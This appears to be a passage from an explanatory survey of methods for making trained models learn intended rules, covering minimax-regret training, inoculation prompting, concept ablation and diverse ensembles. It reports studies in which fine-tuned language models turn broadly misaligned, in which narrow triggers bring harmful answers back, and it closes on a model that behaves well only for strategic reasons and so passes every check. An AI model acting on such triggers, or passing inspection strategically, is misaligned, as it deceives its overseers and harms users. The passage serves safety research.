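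Ordinary training maximizes the average reward, which rare failures barely lower. Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for reaching the cheese, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages about 0.99. If training stops once the average is within 0.02 of the best possible, it can stop while the mouse still runs to the corner every time.

Minimax-regret training instead uses a second program, the adversary, to select the levels where the agent's regret is greatest, and the agent trains on those. Regret is the agent's shortfall from the best possible reward. The corner-seeking mouse has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a regret of 1 when it is elsewhere. The paper proves that if this process gets close enough to its ideal solution, the agent will do nearly as well as possible on any mix of levels available to the adversary. Selecting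 levels by low reward alone would be less useful, because the adversary could choose mazes where walls surround the cheese and no agent can get any reward.

In practice, the adversary stores levels and replays those with the highest estimated regret. A more advanced version also randomly edits these levels. In the corner game, every version succeeded when only 1% of levels separated the goals. The best version, which combined edits with an exact calculation of the highest possible reward, worked in all three games even when just one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

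For most real tasks, nobody can calculate the highest possible reward. A more practical estimate is the highest reward the agent has earned in a given level. This estimate failed in a game with keys and chests, where the agent rarely did well by chance in the levels that mattered, so its regret there looked small. With this estimate, the version that edits levels did worse than ordinary training. When no training level separates the goals, the adversary can find one only if its edits can create it.

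The designers don't have to know what the stand-in is, which is a major advantage over limiting the amount of data. But they must be able to train the agent with a reliable reward in situations that separate the goals. A program could write thousands of unusual complaints for the shop, but the clerk would have no jacket to inspect.

Extra examples also eliminate only the rules they contradict. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were for poisonous fish dishes, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The harmless recipes contradict the general rule "be harmful", and the model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was on a road trip. The model had apparently learned a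 rule narrower than "be harmful" but much broader than "poison the fish".

They found the same problem after mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in the training data. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. When it was also told to format its answers as Python strings, it gave misaligned answers to 25%. Harmful behaviour can return when a question resembles the bad examples, so Kaczér and colleagues' success with a small share of good answers may be partly misleading.

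### Weakening the simplicity bias

Designers could also weaken the bias towards simplicity to make all complex rules easier to learn. This would often make the system perform worse, because the same bias helps networks do well on new cases. Mingard and colleagues showed this by weakening the bias. They also note that too strong a bias makes complex functions hard to find.

A weaker simplicity bias also wouldn't favour the intended rule in particular. The rule about faulty items and a memorized table of order numbers are both more complex than the word rule. In the coloured-digit experiment, the networks that moved furthest from the simplest cue memorized watermarks.

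The right amount of simplicity bias depends on the task. When Teney and colleagues tested their learned activation functions on tabular data, accuracy peaked at low complexity for some datasets and at high complexity for others. They found the activation function that shifted networks from digits towards photographs by scoring candidates on images in which only the photograph predicted the answer. The search therefore depended on examples that separated the two cues, and designers could have trained on those examples directly.

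### Naming the unwanted behaviour

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction when they use the model. A model that already follows instructions needs to change only a little to learn to behave this way when told to, so training puts less pressure on it to change how it behaves the rest of the time.

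Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When the researchers used inoculation, adding "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

This could work because the instruction leaves less loss for training to remove. Suppose the original model gives the first Spanish word a probability of 1 in 1,000. The loss on that word is then about 10 bits, and training can remove most of it by making the model speak Spanish everywhere. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.9, the loss starts at only 0.15 bits.

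Tan and colleagues tested this explanation by first teaching a smaller model that Bob speaks Spanish. They then fine-tuned it on capitalized Spanish answers with the instruction "You are Bob". The instruction reduced the learning of Spanish about as much as one that named the language. A similar test with Alice, a character who writes in capitals, had a weaker effect, so the explanation is plausible but incomplete.

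The method also works against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training examples of insecure code. The model still learned to write insecure code but rarely gave harmful answers to other questions. An instruction describing a model whose code often contains subtle errors also worked, but a nearly identical instruction that didn't mention the errors did not. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the rate of harmful answers fell from about 20% to 3% for GPT-4.1-mini. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) reduced it from 4.75% to zero in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

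Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, came closest to testing the shop's problem. They trained a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Every training review that mentioned ambiance had a score of 3 or 4, and all the others had 2 or less. The test reviews reversed this pattern. Telling the model during training that reviews about ambiance score higher recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Naming an irrelevant feature, such as shoe size, worked much worse.

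The shop could similarly add "Pay if the message contains 'broken'" to its old messages. But that instruction would account for nearly all the clerk's decisions, so training would do little to teach the assistant about faults. Without the instruction, the assistant would have to rely mostly on what it knew about faults from pretraining. The restaurant model, by contrast, still had to read each review to choose between a 3 and a 4, which probably helped it learn the intended task.

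Developers have to know about the unwanted behaviour in advance, and small changes in wording can matter. In a test on flattery, Wichers and colleagues found that changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if…" made the instruction much less effective. They recommend choosing instructions that strongly produce the behaviour in the original model. In four of the five cases they tested, how strongly an instruction did this correlated with how well it worked, at between 0.57 and 0.90. Preliminary experiments also suggested that the protection weakens with longer training.

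### When the behaviour comes back

An inoculated model has learned when to misbehave, and the trigger can be broader than the developers intended. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. When questions used the same format as the 90 answers, models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time.

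The researchers then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of these gave Hitler's name in at most 1% of answers without the instruction, but in close to 100% with it. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also led models to give the name at substantial rates, although results varied widely between training runs. A different inoculation instruction worked much better, and models gave the name only with instructions very close to the original.

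The opposite instruction shares most of its words with the original, so the trigger may itself be a shortcut. Other results are consistent with this. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that instructions bring the behaviour back more strongly when they produce internal activity similar to that of the training instruction, and that this similarity predicts their strength better than text comparisons do. In the version described in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the trigger is an invented word, and negating the instruction often still produced misaligned answers.

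How often the behaviour returns depends on the model and its training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. When another model had written the training answers, the exact inoculation instruction later produced misaligned answers about 22% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was about 12%, and harmless variants of the instruction had no effect. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports only 3 misaligned answers out of 721 in a partial replication with Qwen3-32B. Dubiński and colleagues also found low rates for that model, but with so few misaligned answers, the replication can't show whether a refined form of inoculation does better.

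Anthropic has used inoculation in training its production models, where the training answers come from the model itself and include its reasoning. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, training on the model's own answers and including reasoning both reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) proposes fixing it by restoring the inoculation instruction and training the model to give its normal answers anyway.

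### Blocking a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes an unwanted solution from those that training can easily reach. Researchers first look for directions in the model's internal activity that stand for unwanted concepts. During fine-tuning they remove each direction at every step:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Here h is the list of numbers describing the model's activity at some point, and v is the unwanted direction, scaled to length 1. If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), removing v leaves h′ = (0, 4). Strengthening the blocked concept can no longer lower the loss, so training has to fit the examples in some other way. The researchers remove the direction only during training.

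According to Drake and Eberstadt, this reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in one model and sixfold in another. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* points out that people have to interpret the directions separately for each model, and that nobody has shown whether this works across a wide range of models. The method also requires access to the model's internals, while inoculation requires only the training text.

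In a related experiment from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), a 14-billion-parameter model read the same answers after a description of a reckless speaker and after a description of a careful one. Nadaf identified the main directions in which the model's internal activity differed between the two, then removed them throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. This cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%.

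However, the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained on, and the measure of that advice fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf measured both results with the same kind of alignment score, so a general improvement in the score would produce both. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model can learn a narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned. Removing the directions after training was less effective and eliminated only about a third of the model's misalignment.

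A penalty can also suppress the simpler solution only temporarily. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a penalty on selected internal features that suppressed misalignment during one pass through the data. With longer training, the misalignment gradually returned, even when the penalty was strong. Penalizing additional features that the researchers found later kept it lower. Soligo and colleagues' models similarly returned to the broad rule once the KL penalty was removed.

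A small change in the method can even reverse its effect. Drake and Eberstadt pushed a 7-billion-parameter model away from a direction linked to misalignment, instead of removing the direction, while training the model on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50% on average across three training runs, but pushes in random directions caused no increase. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensated by strengthening the tendency they were trying to suppress. By the same reasoning, pushing the model towards the unwanted trait during training could reduce the pressure to learn it, much as an inoculation instruction does. Runjin Chen and colleagues had already used this approach successfully.

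### Training several models that must differ

The other way to change the set of solutions is to add to it. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, trained many image classifiers together and penalized them for relying on the same features. The total loss was

sum of the models' ordinary losses + λ × sum of their pairwise similarities

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. To measure similarity, they calculated how much each model's output would change if each of its input features changed slightly. Multiplying two models' sensitivities feature by feature and adding up the results gives a high number when both depend on the same features. If one refund assistant responds only to "broken" and another only to "leaks", the sum is zero.

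One experiment tested this on images made of four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a small photograph. During training, every block revealed the answer. In each test, only one block did, and guessing would score 50%.

| Models trained | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary models | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 models with the penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
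| 32 models with the penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 models with the penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Trained with only that block informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Each figure is for the best model on that test. All 32 ordinary models relied on the digit, although they started from different random weights. With the penalty, some models learned each of the other blocks, but more models still relied on the digit and clothing blocks than on the other two.

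The gains were much smaller with real photographs. In one dataset, the training photographs showed activities in typical places, such as climbing on rock, and the test photographs showed them in other places, such as climbing on ice. Accuracy rose from 64.9% to 67.1% with the best of 64 models, while two ordinary penalties reached 67.0%. The researchers used the test results to identify the best model, so the gain also depends on having a way to identify it.

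The training photographs can't show which solution is intended, because the same labels could have been meant for recognizing places. Teney and colleagues argue that no choice of architecture or penalty can supply this information, so designers have to add it when they choose among the models.

Later methods try to make this choice with less human effort. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) trains several classifiers to agree on the labelled examples but disagree on new, unlabelled ones. People then label a few of the most informative new examples and keep the classifier that gets them right. The shop could do this with its first messages about clothes, asking the clerk to inspect only the items on which the assistants disagreed, and nobody would have to suspect the word "broken" in advance.

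The new examples still have to be ones on which the rules give different answers, and these can be hard to get. *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023) explores using generated images instead. But in one test with coloured shapes, only about 10 to 15% of the models avoided relying on colour, and adding more images for their predictions to differ on hardly helped.

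Labels can distinguish between candidate solutions only if the candidates behave differently on cases that people can collect and judge. A refund assistant that behaved well for strategic reasons could answer all of the shop's messages correctly. It would then pass the clerk's inspection, and minimax-regret training would have no regret to minimize.
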